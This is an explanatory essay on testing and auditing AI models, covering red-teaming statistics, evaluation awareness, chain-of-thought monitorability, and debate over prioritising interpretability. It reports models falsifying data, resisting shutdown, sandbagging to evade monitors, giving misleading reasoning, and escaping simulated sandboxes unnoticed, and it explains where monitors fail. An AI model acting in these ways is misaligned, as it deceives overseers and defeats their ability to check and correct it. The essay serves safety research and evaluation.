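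Most importantly, the bound holds only if deployment resembles the tests. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models. In 20,000 runs with a prompt that explained the harm inaccurate data would cause, Astra falsified nothing, which gives an upper bound of 0.015%. In another 10,000 runs without the explanation, Astra falsified data labels 17 times, a rate of 0.17%, or about eleven times that bound. Anyone who had seen only the first set of runs and assumed that users would always explain the harm would have badly underestimated the rate of falsification.

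Developers can make their tests more realistic. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a November 2026 paper in which Anthropic argued that single prompts and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves in real situations, and called for tests that follow a conversation as it develops. OpenAI's replayed tasks are more realistic still, but they come from the company's own engineers, and OpenAI warns that outside customers may use the model differently.

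### Searching for failures on purpose

Red-teamers don't wait for a rare failure to turn up. Suppose a fault appears in 1 in a million ordinary conversations. A developer who samples 3,000 of them has a 0.3% chance of seeing it. A red-teamer who suspects that the fault involves, say, forged authorisation might concentrate on conversations in which it appears 1 time in 1,000. The same 3,000 attempts then have a 95% chance of finding it. (These numbers are invented.)

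The red-teamer's advantage comes from choosing unusual inputs, which is why the 3/*n* rule no longer applies. A failure proves that the fault exists but doesn't show how often users will encounter it. If 3,000 attempts find nothing, the model may be safe, or the red-teamer may have tried the wrong inputs. In Filan's example of a model that changes its behaviour when it sees the factors of a huge number, nobody could find the input that triggers the change.

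Red-teaming scores therefore need careful reading. The security company Gray Swan tested Astra on 1,810 selected attacks that hide malicious instructions in outside content, such as a web page. It estimated that 8.5% would succeed within 15 attempts, against 27.0% for Sol. This is good evidence that Astra resists such attacks better than Sol, but 8.5% isn't the share of customers who will be successfully attacked. In OpenAI's test with a fixed set of jailbreaks, older models did worse partly because the attackers had designed the prompts to beat them. OpenAI took half of those prompts from an attacker it hadn't used in training, which is a sensible way to check that the model can resist more than the attacks it was trained on.

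Red-teaming can support a more limited bound. If 300 independent red-teamers with similar skills all fail, then at most about 1% of people like them would succeed. But the next attacker may have a better method, and attackers share what works. OpenAI gives a similar warning about Astra's perfect score on the forbidden shortcut. That score covers only two planted services in one kind of hacking challenge.

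### When the model recognises a test

A model may be able to tell a test from deployment even when the test's designers cannot. Apollo found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At Astra's maximum setting, the share was 50.6%. Given this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

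In the worst case, a model always behaves well when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share *a* of *n* tests, only the other (1 − *a*)*n* are informative, and the statistical upper bound on its failure rate becomes 3/((1 − *a*)*n*). With 3,000 clean tests of which the model recognises half, the bound is 1 failure in 500 instead of 1 in 1,000. If it recognises them all, the tests provide no bound. This correction still assumes that the tests the model doesn't recognise are typical of deployment.

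More realistic tests help considerably. When OpenAI replayed the coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of cases and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. OpenAI also asked a model to pick the real session from a pair. It picked Astra's simulated session 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell the two apart. Astra had 53% fewer serious flags than Sol overall, and about 57% fewer when OpenAI excluded every task on which either model had mentioned being tested, so stated suspicion of being tested doesn't explain Astra's better result.

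These figures all come from reasoning text, so they miss any case where the model suspects it is being tested but doesn't write that down. Steering, as in Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.5, is one way to look for such cases.

Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better, either. In AISI's cybersecurity simulations, Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, and it attacked anyway in some runs. AISI couldn't say how far that belief influenced the attacks. If Astra attacks only targets that it correctly believes to be fake, the result is much weaker evidence of how it would act in the real world. But AISI noted that in earlier security incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going beyond their instructions. DeepMind's shutdown study has a milder form of this ambiguity. In 89% of the runs in which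 Gemini disobeyed despite the advance warning, it considered that the shutdown message might be part of the real challenge.

The problem has probably grown since September. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's blog review of the system card for OpenAI's next models, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

### When the reasoning text is incomplete

The chain of thought is probably the most informative thing a black-box tester can read. DeepMind's explanation of shutdown resistance started from it, and the counts of evaluation awareness depend on it entirely. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that monitoring it can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), recommended that developers invest in such monitoring but warned that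 it might be fragile.

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing from its actions, its outputs and other evidence. Monitoring the chain of thought is easier when a model has to write out its reasoning on hard problems and can't easily control what it writes, but both conditions weakened during 2026.

AISI measures how much a model can do without written reasoning by giving it competition maths problems and noting how long the hardest ones it can solve would take a person. In the September system card, Astra's figure was 30.9 minutes and Sol's was 3.6. AISI cautioned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's later findings, gives about 40 minutes for Astra and at most 6 for earlier models.

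Models' control over their reasoning text changed just as fast. In March, OpenAI published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. Researchers tell a model to follow a rule in its reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, and check whether it does. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking managed this in 0.3% of cases when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long. Shorter reasoning is easier to control, so a fair comparison needs equal lengths. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, the September system card gives 1.7% for GPT-5.5, 16.1% for Sol and 60.9% for Astra.

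A model may also give a misleading account without being told to. In one of OpenAI's tests, which used health questions, testers changed the prompt in a way that shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. A monitor reading that reasoning would have had trouble detecting the influence. More often, Astra's reasoning was simply shorter than Sol's and left out the evidence a monitor needed.

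OpenAI concluded that Astra's chain of thought was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. When its researchers told the models to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's cases but fewer than 11% of Astra's. If a developer relied only on a monitor with Astra's catch rate, and its model were really trying to avoid detection, the monitor could flag nothing in 3,000 transcripts and the failure rate could still be 1 in 110 or higher.

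That example is deliberately pessimistic. Most of this evidence comes from experiments in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring. Overall, Astra broke fewer security and safety rules than Sol in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide complicated reasoning inside innocent-looking text. On tasks that required long reasoning, a monitor that saw both the text and the actions always caught the model. In a test of sabotage within OpenAI's code, a sensitive monitor that also saw both missed almost nothing.

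Deliberate underperformance is harder to catch because it may leave no suspicious action behind. A wrong answer looks the same whether the model couldn't do better or underperformed on purpose. On the same test of dangerous knowledge, the first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring system caught almost none of the cases for either model, even though it had access to everything the models wrote and did. This is the clearest gap in purely black-box oversight, and it affects the tests that developers use to decide which safeguards a model needs.

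OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) predicts that the trend will continue as models become more intelligent. Better initial training and some changes in architecture let models do more without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase their control over what they write. The paper calls measures of these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability.

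Outside experts also worry about model architecture. Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before it writes a word. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several experts worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent, since competitors might take the technique much further. OpenAI says it is quite confident that the architecture didn't cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning.

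In May, AISI's *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 interviews with experts to set out how oversight might erode. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that monitorability depends on were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

For one December result, AISI asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. But the model refused in 64% of all runs, so about 16% of runs ended in an undetected escape. AISI was also testing a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught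 nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

OpenAI no longer relies on black-box monitoring alone. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra says the findings underline the need for auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought. In October, the company described a monitoring system whose first layer is a set of probes on the model's activations, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. The probes are a first filter that uses little compute, and language models still review the reasoning and actions. OpenAI skips the probes and goes straight to that review for its own staff's coding sessions and for reinforcement learning runs of its most advanced models.

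### What outside auditors need to see

A developer can look inside its own model, but outside auditors depend on what the developer gives them. In 2024, Casper and colleagues argued that sending prompts and reading answers was not enough for a rigorous audit. With the weights, auditors can compute stronger attacks, study the internals, and fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to bring out abilities it doesn't normally show. Documents, training data and internal test results help them decide where to look. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to state what access they had, so that readers could judge the results.

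The obvious objection to giving auditors a model's weights is security, because each additional copy is another chance for someone to steal them. Casper and colleagues proposed technical, physical and legal safeguards, such as having auditors work on the developer's premises. But only part of their argument for greater access supports interpretability, because an auditor who fine-tunes a model or reads its training records has more than black-box access and may still learn nothing about how the network computes its answers.

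The external tests of Astra still fell far short of this proposal. Apollo had three days and could see the model's reasoning for two of them. It compared Astra's evaluation awareness with that of GPT-5.5 because it had no access to Sol's reasoning. AISI ran out of time for its tests of how well monitors can follow Astra when it acts as an agent. Summaries of the model's reasoning were also missing from up to 80% of some long runs. OpenAI did publish these limits, as Casper and colleagues had asked.

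TechRadar's *We can’t control AI if we can’t control where it gets its information* summarises a September 2026 essay by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. He wrote that OpenAI was becoming less able to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring, and he called for safety thresholds that third-party auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

More time and complete reasoning text would have improved the audits of Astra without anyone looking inside the model. These are probably the easiest things for a developer to provide, but they would help less against deliberate underperformance. An auditor might see only wrong answers no matter how many prompts they tried, but fine-tuning the model might show whether it could give the right ones.

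## Is interpretability necessary, and would that make it the top priority?

A deceptive model can give its testers the answers they hope for. Faking its internal processing seems much harder, because that processing has to produce the deceptive answers. To lie well about a fact, for instance, a model needs some internal record of the truth, and a researcher who found that record could compare it with the model's answer. Many people conclude that developers can't verify that a very capable model is honest without looking inside it, which would make interpretability necessary.

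### What Amodei and Murphy claimed

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives the best-known version of this argument in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He compares looking for deceit in a model's behaviour to asking people whether they are terrorists. Their answers may reveal something, but nobody should rely on them. He wants a "brain scan" for AI models that would probably find many kinds of problem, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that a jailbreak could exploit. He calls it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how very powerful, autonomous systems work.

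Amodei expects developers to combine interpretability with training methods, much as a doctor scans a patient, prescribes a drug and scans again. He does not say that interpretability is the only route to safety. He also says that partial success would help, since every advance lets developers diagnose more problems. His essay therefore supports the claim that interpretability is very useful better than the claim that it is necessary.

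He calls interpretability arguably more important than the constant stream of new models, and he urges Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into it. But he compares it only with building more capable AI, not with red-teaming or other safety work. He also recommends transparency laws and export controls on chips, but he thinks people should do all of these things anyway, so he doesn't have to choose between them.

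Evan Murphy came closer to claiming that interpretability is necessary in a 2022 essay. He started from Hubinger's 2020 survey of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI. Murphy thought their hardest problem was inner alignment, making sure a trained model pursues the objective its developers trained it on. In his view, none of the 11 could achieve this with any confidence using the technology of the time, and all of them relied on tools for looking inside models.

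One of the proposals is debate, in which models argue against each other and a judge picks the winner. Debate may be safe only if each model aims only to win the current debate. A model with plans beyond it could argue just as well for now, but a good enough interpretability tool might reveal the difference. Murphy accepted that developers would always have to pair interpretability with some such proposal to make AI safe. But he thought interpretability could remove an obstacle that many proposals share, and was likely to be necessary, or at least very valuable.

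All 11 proposals depend on the same kind of tool, but they come from one researcher's survey, and other proposals may not depend on it. AI control, for example, aims to prevent a model from doing harm even if it has bad goals, and much of it consists of monitoring and restricting the model's actions. Murphy also worried that interpretability might succeed by ordinary standards and still not be good enough. A lie detector that is right 99% of the time would be impressive, but errors in the other 1% of cases might be too dangerous with a system that could cause a catastrophe.

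### Does the same doubt apply to white-box tools?

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) argues against a view he used to hold. Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, first wrote the essay to rebut the claim that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception. He changed the framing because he realised that Amodei had not explicitly said this.

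The usual argument rejects black-box methods because a clever model could fool them. Nanda calls this an isolated demand for rigour because it doesn't hold white-box methods to the same standard, and they have serious problems too. Sparse autoencoders rebuild a model's activations imperfectly and often miss things. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If Sonnet contains a billion, the researchers found about 3%.

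Researchers also have no known correct account of a network to check their explanations against, so they can't easily measure how much they have understood. Nanda thinks that models combine some tidy structure with a huge number of odd rules and half-learned behaviors. He guesses that deception would be in the tidy part but says he can't be sure. If researchers find no sign of deception, they may have missed it, and he asks whether they would need to understand 90% of a model or 99.99% to rule it out.

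Finally, a capable model might learn to hide its thoughts from interpretability tools. Cryptography gives this worry some support, because a network's weights could in principle contain a deceptive behaviour that no feasible search would find. Dmitry Vaintrob accepts this in *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* but doubts that ordinary training produces such networks. He points out that no general method can prove how an arbitrary program will behave, yet engineers have formally verified important human-written programs, including versions of the Linux kernel. Trained networks might also be easier to check than the worst case, because training can only find learnable programs. This is a good reply to the claim that hiding is inevitable, but it is less reassuring about a model that knows about the tools and has a motive to evade them.

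Nanda concludes that no current line of research, white-box or black-box, is likely to provide highly reliable safeguards for a superintelligent system. By "highly reliable" he means something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He sees three options: not building such a system, hoping that earlier AI systems can find better methods, or deploying it without fully reliable safeguards. He isn't very confident about this, partly because he can't predict what huge numbers of AI researchers working on interpretability would discover.

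If developers can't reach near-certainty even with interpretability, then interpretability is necessary only in an empty sense. Supporters also have to show that it can make near-certainty possible.

Nanda also listed black-box methods that go well beyond asking a model questions. Testers could edit a model's chain of thought to make it believe it has already concluded that it isn't being tested. They could question many copies separately and look for inconsistencies, or train false beliefs into the model to trick it. For the powerful systems that come before superintelligence, he thought interpretability was one reasonable method among several, and monitoring the chain of thought would probably yield benefits more easily.

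That ranking is from May 2025, and the chain of thought of leading models became less informative during 2026. A commenter on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, who works on AI control, had thought it reasonably likely that the models most in need of control would reason in ways that people can't observe. A less informative chain of thought strengthens the case for interpretability, but it doesn't make interpretability necessary. In his own research, the commenter already assumed that nobody could monitor the chain of thought, and he looked for other ways to control the model.

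### Segerie's critique and the answers to it

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who teaches AI safety, had criticized the case for interpretability more broadly in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). He went through Nanda's list of possible benefits and argued that other methods would probably achieve most of them better. For example, if a company announced that it had caught a language model deceiving people, he would expect it to have done so with ordinary prompting.

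Segerie doubted that an auditor could recognise danger by inspecting a model's parts. A feature that responds to pictures of guns might belong to a violent system or to one that warns people about weapons. He also borrowed Hubinger's point that a model could be ready to deceive without thinking about deception during the audit. A robot that cleans factories has no reason to plan for a jungle, but it might start planning if it were put in one. This point weakens the opening argument considerably, because an auditor can compare a lie with the model's record of the truth only once the model has something to lie about.

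One critic in the comments replied that this was the wrong way to judge a new science, since nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before anyone understood it. The critic called interpretability the clear best bet for a principled understanding of deep learning, and thought this enough to recommend it. Segerie answered that this argument proves too much, and that people can only judge a research direction by examining its particular promises and difficulties. The critic did agree with him that junior researchers were probably putting too much weight on interpretability. These views are consistent, because someone can consider a field vital and still think the next recruit should work on something else.

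Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research, debated Segerie that September. In the transcript, *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss interpretability* (2023), Bushnaq concedes that interpretability then had basically no practical use, but says that this is normal for a new science. His argument that it can succeed starts with the fact that language models cope with text they have never seen. A polynomial with as many parameters as GPT-3 (175 billion), fitted to GPT-3's training text, would memorise that text and fail badly on anything new. GPT-3 does much better, so he infers that it runs an algorithm whose description is much shorter than its list of weights.

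He thinks researchers have been looking for this algorithm in the wrong place. Someone trying to work out what a laptop is doing from its electrical activity would do better to first recover something like program code than to ask which transistor belongs to the web browser. Neurons may be just as poor a starting point for understanding a network. Segerie called this one of the best arguments he had heard that interpretability is feasible, but replied that a short description isn't necessarily one that people can understand.

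Bushnaq also argued that interpretability is close to necessary, because he thinks nobody can safely align a system much smarter than themselves without understanding it. Physicists can build a billion-dollar machine that works the first time because they have a solid theory of how its parts behave. People who detect deception from outside a model have no comparable theory for predicting whether their methods will still work on a much smarter one.

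This is a strong argument if developers insist on training such a system and will get only one chance. Segerie wanted to avoid that situation by building systems from small, limited parts whose reasoning people could follow. He thought it fairly plausible that models would do most of their complicated thinking in English. Models have since become better at reasoning without writing anything down, which makes this alternative less promising than it was in 2023. He also put great weight on coordination between companies and governments. With enough coordination, nobody would build a system they couldn't control, so there would be no such system to inspect.

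In his essay replying to Segerie, Vaintrob answers the objection that understanding a whole network would take too many resources. An engineer can calculate whether a bridge will stand without tracking the vibrations of its crystals. If large-scale behaviours in a network are similarly independent of small details, a tool might be able to check for deception without explaining every neuron. Perhaps only a few such behaviours are active at each word, in which case the check would take few resources.

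Vaintrob doesn't consider any of his hopeful scenarios more than 50% likely. He is most sympathetic to the objection that interpretability won't be ready in time. He says the scenarios don't show that interpretability is more important than coordination, politics, black-box testing or red-teaming, but he thinks they should convince a reasonable person that "some amount" of fundamental research is needed. However, the scenarios don't rule out success without this research, so they show only that some of it is worth funding.

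### Necessary for which goal?

Much of this disagreement comes from people having different goals. If the goal is near-certainty that a system much smarter than any human has no hidden aims, behaviour alone could hardly provide it, for the reasons Amodei gives. Anyone who wants to train such a system and be nearly certain about it therefore probably needs to understand its internals. This no longer applies if governments prevent people from building the system, or if engineers find a way to build it from parts they already understand.

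A more modest goal is to reduce the risk from earlier systems, which could do great harm but can't evade every safeguard. Here interpretability can be useful without being necessary. Nanda imagines several layers of defence, each with different gaps, including lightweight probes that trigger more resource-intensive checks, as in OpenAI's monitoring system. If the probes broke, the developer could run the intensive checks more often, which would use more resources but might reduce the risk by the same amount.

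In an interview that Wiblin recorded in July 2025, Nanda said his own hopes had moved towards the modest goal, from a low chance that interpretability would be an incredibly big deal to a high chance that it would be a medium big deal. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* explains the matching approach that his team adopted later that year. The change makes interpretability less essential but not obviously less valuable. With invented numbers, a 2% chance of a benefit of 100 is worth 2, and a 50% chance of a benefit of 5 is worth 2.5.

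### Proving guilt and proving innocence

The goal also depends on what the developer is trying to prove. Nanda is more optimistic about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned than to show that it is safe. A single clear finding could be enough to show misalignment, whereas showing safety requires confidence that there is no misalignment to find.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model is deceptive. It has a tool that finds a recognisable mechanism for deception in 20% of deceptive models and wrongly reports one in 0.1% of honest models. If the tool finds something, the chance that the model is deceptive is

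0.1 × 0.2 / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.001) ≈ 96%

If the tool finds nothing, the chance is

0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.999) ≈ 8.2%

The tool therefore gives almost conclusive evidence when a model is deceptive, but almost no evidence when it isn't. For a clean result to bring the chance of deception down to 0.1%, the tool would have to catch about 99.1% of deceptive models. The developer would also have to know that it did, which would require testing it on many truly deceptive models.

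Even strong evidence that a model is deceptive may not persuade other people. The commenter who works on control distinguished finding a deceptive AI from convincing others that you have found one, and was somewhat sceptical that the second would be possible. In the example above, suppose a sceptic initially saw only a 0.1% chance that the model was deceptive. If the sceptic accepts the tool's error rates, the same discovery raises that chance to about 17%. The estimate will rise less if the sceptic also doubts the error rates, perhaps because the company would lose a fortune by withdrawing the model.

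This matters because people's starting estimates differ so widely. Amodei observes that some people find the theoretical arguments that AI may become deceptive completely compelling, while others find them laughable. He thinks the debate became so polarised partly because nobody can catch a model "red-handed" while it is thinking deceitfully. If interpretability made that possible, it could narrow the disagreement, which more theoretical argument probably can't do.

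Often the question is only whether a model did one particular thing on purpose. If a coding model leaves a security hole in important software, for example, it may have made a mistake or planted the hole deliberately. Nanda expects strange cases like this and thinks interpretability may be very good at suggesting explanations, which investigators can then check by other means. This is an easier task for interpretability, because a tool doesn't need to be trustworthy if a separate experiment can confirm the explanation it suggests.

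Interpretability still isn't necessary for every case of this kind. Google DeepMind's researchers explained Gemini's resistance to shutdown by rewriting the instructions and seeing what changed. This was possible because they could run the scenario thousands of times. If an incident happened once and investigators can't reproduce it, they have much less to work with. To use interpretability then, they would need to have kept the model and the full text of what it read and wrote so that they could reconstruct its activations.

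### When success requires two things

Even if interpretability is necessary, it may be a poor use of the next dollar. Segerie repeats Shah's worry about a scenario in which one company inspects its model, discovers that it would cause a catastrophe, and decides not to deploy it. Another company then builds a similar model without inspecting it, and the catastrophe happens anyway. In this scenario, safety requires both that somebody can detect the danger and that everybody who could build the system holds back.

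Let *a* be the chance that interpretability can detect the danger, and *b* the chance that everyone holds back if it does. The chance of success is

*P* = *a* × *b*

Suppose that *a* is 0.50 and *b* is 0.10, so that *P* is 0.05. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) A funder has enough money to raise *a* to 0.52 or *b* to 0.13, but not both. Spending on interpretability raises *P* to 0.052, a gain of 0.002. Spending on coordination raises *P* to 0.065, a gain of 0.015. Coordination is the better choice because its gain is 7.5 times as large, even though success is impossible without interpretability.

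Now suppose that *a* is 0.05 and *b* is 0.60, so that *P* is 0.03. If the same money still adds 0.02 to *a* or 0.03 to *b*, interpretability adds 0.012 to *P* and coordination adds 0.0015, one-eighth as much. Interpretability and coordination are necessary in both cases, so necessity can't determine which ranks higher.

When success requires both inputs, as in these cases, the money should go to the one it improves by the larger percentage. In the first case it improves *a* by 4% and *b* by 30%, and in the second it improves *a* by 40% and *b* by 5%. People who call a problem "the bottleneck" often mean roughly that the input is in such a bad state that a small absolute improvement is a large relative one. But if no amount of money would improve that input, spending on it achieves nothing, however necessary it is.

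Under the formula, the two kinds of work also support each other, because a good warning system becomes more valuable as the world gets better at acting on warnings.

### When either would be enough

Other safety methods can replace each other. A developer who wants to find a fault before release doesn't care whether an interpretability audit or a red-teamer finds it. Now let *a* be the chance that the audit catches the fault, and *b* the chance that red-teaming catches it. If the two succeed or fail independently, the fault escapes only when both miss it, so

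*P* = 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

Neither method is necessary, since each can succeed without the other, but one of them can still be the top priority. The table shows both formulas applied to the same invented numbers.

| What success requires | *a* | *b* | *P* | Gain from adding 0.02 to *a* | Gain from adding 0.03 to *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.015 |
| Either | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.018 | 0.015 |
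| Both | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.012 | 0.0015 |
| Either | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.008 | 0.0285 |

For each pair of starting values, the better investment depends on whether both methods must work or either one is enough. A funder could know exactly how good each method is and how much the money would improve it, and still choose wrongly by misjudging which requirement applies.

If red-teaming improves, an interpretability audit becomes less valuable because there are fewer faults left for it to find. Some people can therefore treat progress in black-box testing as a reason to spend less on interpretability, though others who want to combine the two see it as a reason to spend more.

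*P* depends heavily on the assumption that the methods fail independently. In the row where the audit catches half of all faults and red-teaming catches a tenth, *P* is 0.50 if red-teaming catches only faults that the audit would catch anyway, and 0.60 if it catches only faults that the audit misses. Nanda similarly argues that interpretability adds value even if it is no more accurate than other methods, as long as it makes different mistakes. So a funder needs to know which faults each method misses, as well as how many.

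Real safety efforts mix both structures. A developer may need both to detect a danger and to act on it, but have several ways to do each. The coordination Segerie hopes for could be another route to safety. If countries agreed not to build dangerous systems at all, success would no longer depend on detecting anything, and interpretability would matter only if the agreement failed.

### What else a claim of priority requires

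The examples assume that the funder already knows how much each method would improve, which in practice is the hardest part to estimate. People who compare causes often call this tractability, meaning how much progress an extra unit of effort would bring. A problem can be important and still be nearly impossible to make progress on. Bushnaq's argument that networks contain short descriptions and Segerie's reply that people might not understand those descriptions are both about tractability.

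Current spending matters because the first researchers in a field can usually pick the easiest problems with the largest rewards. A neglected field, meaning one that gets little money or labour relative to its importance, probably has more of these problems left. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, says that mechanistic interpretability grew from probably a handful of people to potentially hundreds in the five years to 2025. If, as an illustration, progress increases with the logarithm of the number of researchers, then the 201st researcher adds about a nineteenth as much as the 11th did.

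Growth can also make a field easier to work in. Amodei thought 2025 was an ideal time to join because recent results on circuits had opened many directions that people could pursue in parallel. If he was right, interpretability had become both less neglected and more tractable, and nobody can tell from the number of researchers alone which change was larger.

Segerie had evidence that many new researchers were choosing interpretability. At the end of a 2023 training course for people entering AI safety, 14 of the 16 research projects were on interpretability. In one series of technical hackathons, those on interpretability attracted about three times as many participants as the others. These figures show what attracted beginners, many of whom may have left the field later, but they suggest that someone choosing a first project shouldn't assume interpretability is short of people.

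A funder should also ask who would otherwise pay for the work. Amodei says Anthropic will try to use interpretability to gain a commercial advantage, especially in industries where customers want explanations. A company with that motive would probably fund some of the research without a charity's help. The charity might achieve more by supporting work that no company expects to profit from, including fundamental research whose results everyone could use.

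The best choice for a funder may not be the best choice for a particular person. Amodei recommends interpretability to academics because much of the work doesn't require enormous computing power. He recommends it to neuroscientists because they can collect data from artificial networks much more easily than from biological ones, and can apply some of the conclusions to neuroscience. An excellent neuroscientist might do more good in interpretability than in AI policy, even if the next dollar does more good in policy. Segerie accepted a similar exception for people with a strong comparative advantage in interpretability.

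### Starting early

If interpretability is necessary, the best argument for prioritizing it is lead time, the delay between starting a line of research and having a result that people can use. If developers will need interpretability when they build a very powerful system, and the research takes many years, somebody has to start it long before then. A funder who always chooses the work that reduces risk most this year might never fund it.

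In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), a dialogue between AI safety researchers, one participant uses the term "industrial policy" for supporting mechanistic interpretability because it seems promising, even while other methods work better. Governments sometimes subsidise a young industry that can't yet compete with foreign firms, in the hope that it will eventually outgrow them. A funder who takes this approach still has to compare interpretability with other methods at some point, because support that continues regardless of results is no longer a bet on its success.

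Potts calls the opposing view "wait and see". On this view, gathering evidence about models in a messy way is a better use of resources at this early stage than stopping to work out deeper theories. He finds some caution reasonable, but says that even if he held this view, he would hope somebody else was working on the alternative.

A short calculation shows when waiting is expensive. Suppose the research takes *L* years and the dangerous system arrives after *T* years, where *T* is uncertain. If the funder starts immediately, the research is ready in time as long as *T* is at least *L*. If the funder waits *d* years, *T* has to be at least *L* + *d*. So the delay reduces the chance of being ready by

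P(*L* ≤ *T* < *L* + *d*)

Starting early helps most when the research would finish at around the time people expect to need it. Some invented forecasts illustrate this for research that takes six years and could start now or in two years. Someone who expects powerful AI very soon might see an 8% chance that it is at least six years away and a 5% chance that it is at least eight years away, so starting now adds only 3 percentage points to the chance of being ready. Someone who expects AI much later might put the same two chances at 97% and 95%, so starting now adds 2 points. For someone who puts them at 50% and 35%, it adds 15 points. If the research is necessary but will almost certainly finish too late, that is a reason to slow AI down or look for a substitute.

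Amodei's own forecasts make this a serious problem. In 2025 he bet strongly that interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. He also thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. If they do arrive that early and his bet is right, reliable diagnosis will come at least three years too late. Anthropic's target was more ambitious than his bet, aiming for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

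Amodei suggested that export controls might give democratic countries a lead of one or two years, and that they could use part of it to get interpretability ready. That wouldn't close a three-year gap, but it could matter a great deal if the gap turned out to be smaller. He also thinks partial progress helps, so he doesn't regard finishing late as a complete failure.

AI systems might also soon be able to do years of interpretability work in a few weeks, in which case a funder might do better to wait and pay for the work then. Nanda thought this was reasonably likely to happen before superintelligence, though he expected overseeing and controlling other AI to be a more urgent use of such systems. Bushnaq was wary of relying on AI systems to solve alignment, because any system smart enough to invent what humans can't would frighten him, and developers would have to trust it before they had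 the tools to check it.

There is another problem with arguing that the next researcher should join because somebody must start early. By 2025, perhaps hundreds of people were already working on interpretability. Another researcher helps only if more people can speed up the research. But if they can speed it up now, they could probably do so later too, so waiting does less harm. The argument is therefore strongest for the parts of interpretability that take time however much money is available, such as training people to lead research teams or answering questions that nobody can ask until earlier ones are answered.

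## Do white-box methods beat black-box methods in direct comparisons?

Funders can judge whether interpretability has become useful by comparing it with other methods on the same problem. Researchers have run several such comparisons since 2025. Black-box methods won most of them, usually because investigators could get the model to reveal what they were looking for. White-box methods did slightly better when the model's explanations were missing or false.

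### How an auditing game works

In an auditing game, one group trains a hidden behaviour into a model, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. The organisers know the answer, so they can mark the investigators' conclusions, which nobody can do for a real model with unknown faults. To measure what a tool contributes, they compare investigators who have it with investigators who don't:

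added value = success rate with the tool − success rate without it

Both groups need the same model, the same amount of time and the same other tools. Otherwise the difference might come from extra effort.

Marks and colleagues ran the first large game of this kind in 2025, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to seek high scores from its reward model, the system that scores answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the hidden objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026, *AuditBench*). The teams could choose from several techniques, and according to *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026), they identified the objective by inspecting the features of a sparse autoencoder.

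This was good evidence that people can find a hidden objective with the help of interpretability, but much weaker evidence of how much interpretability helped, because one model and four teams are a tiny sample. If teams of this kind succeeded only 40% of the time (an invented figure), at least three out of four would still succeed in about 18% of games. The organisers couldn't repeat the game with the same people, because they had already learned the answer.

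### Fifty-six models and one investigator

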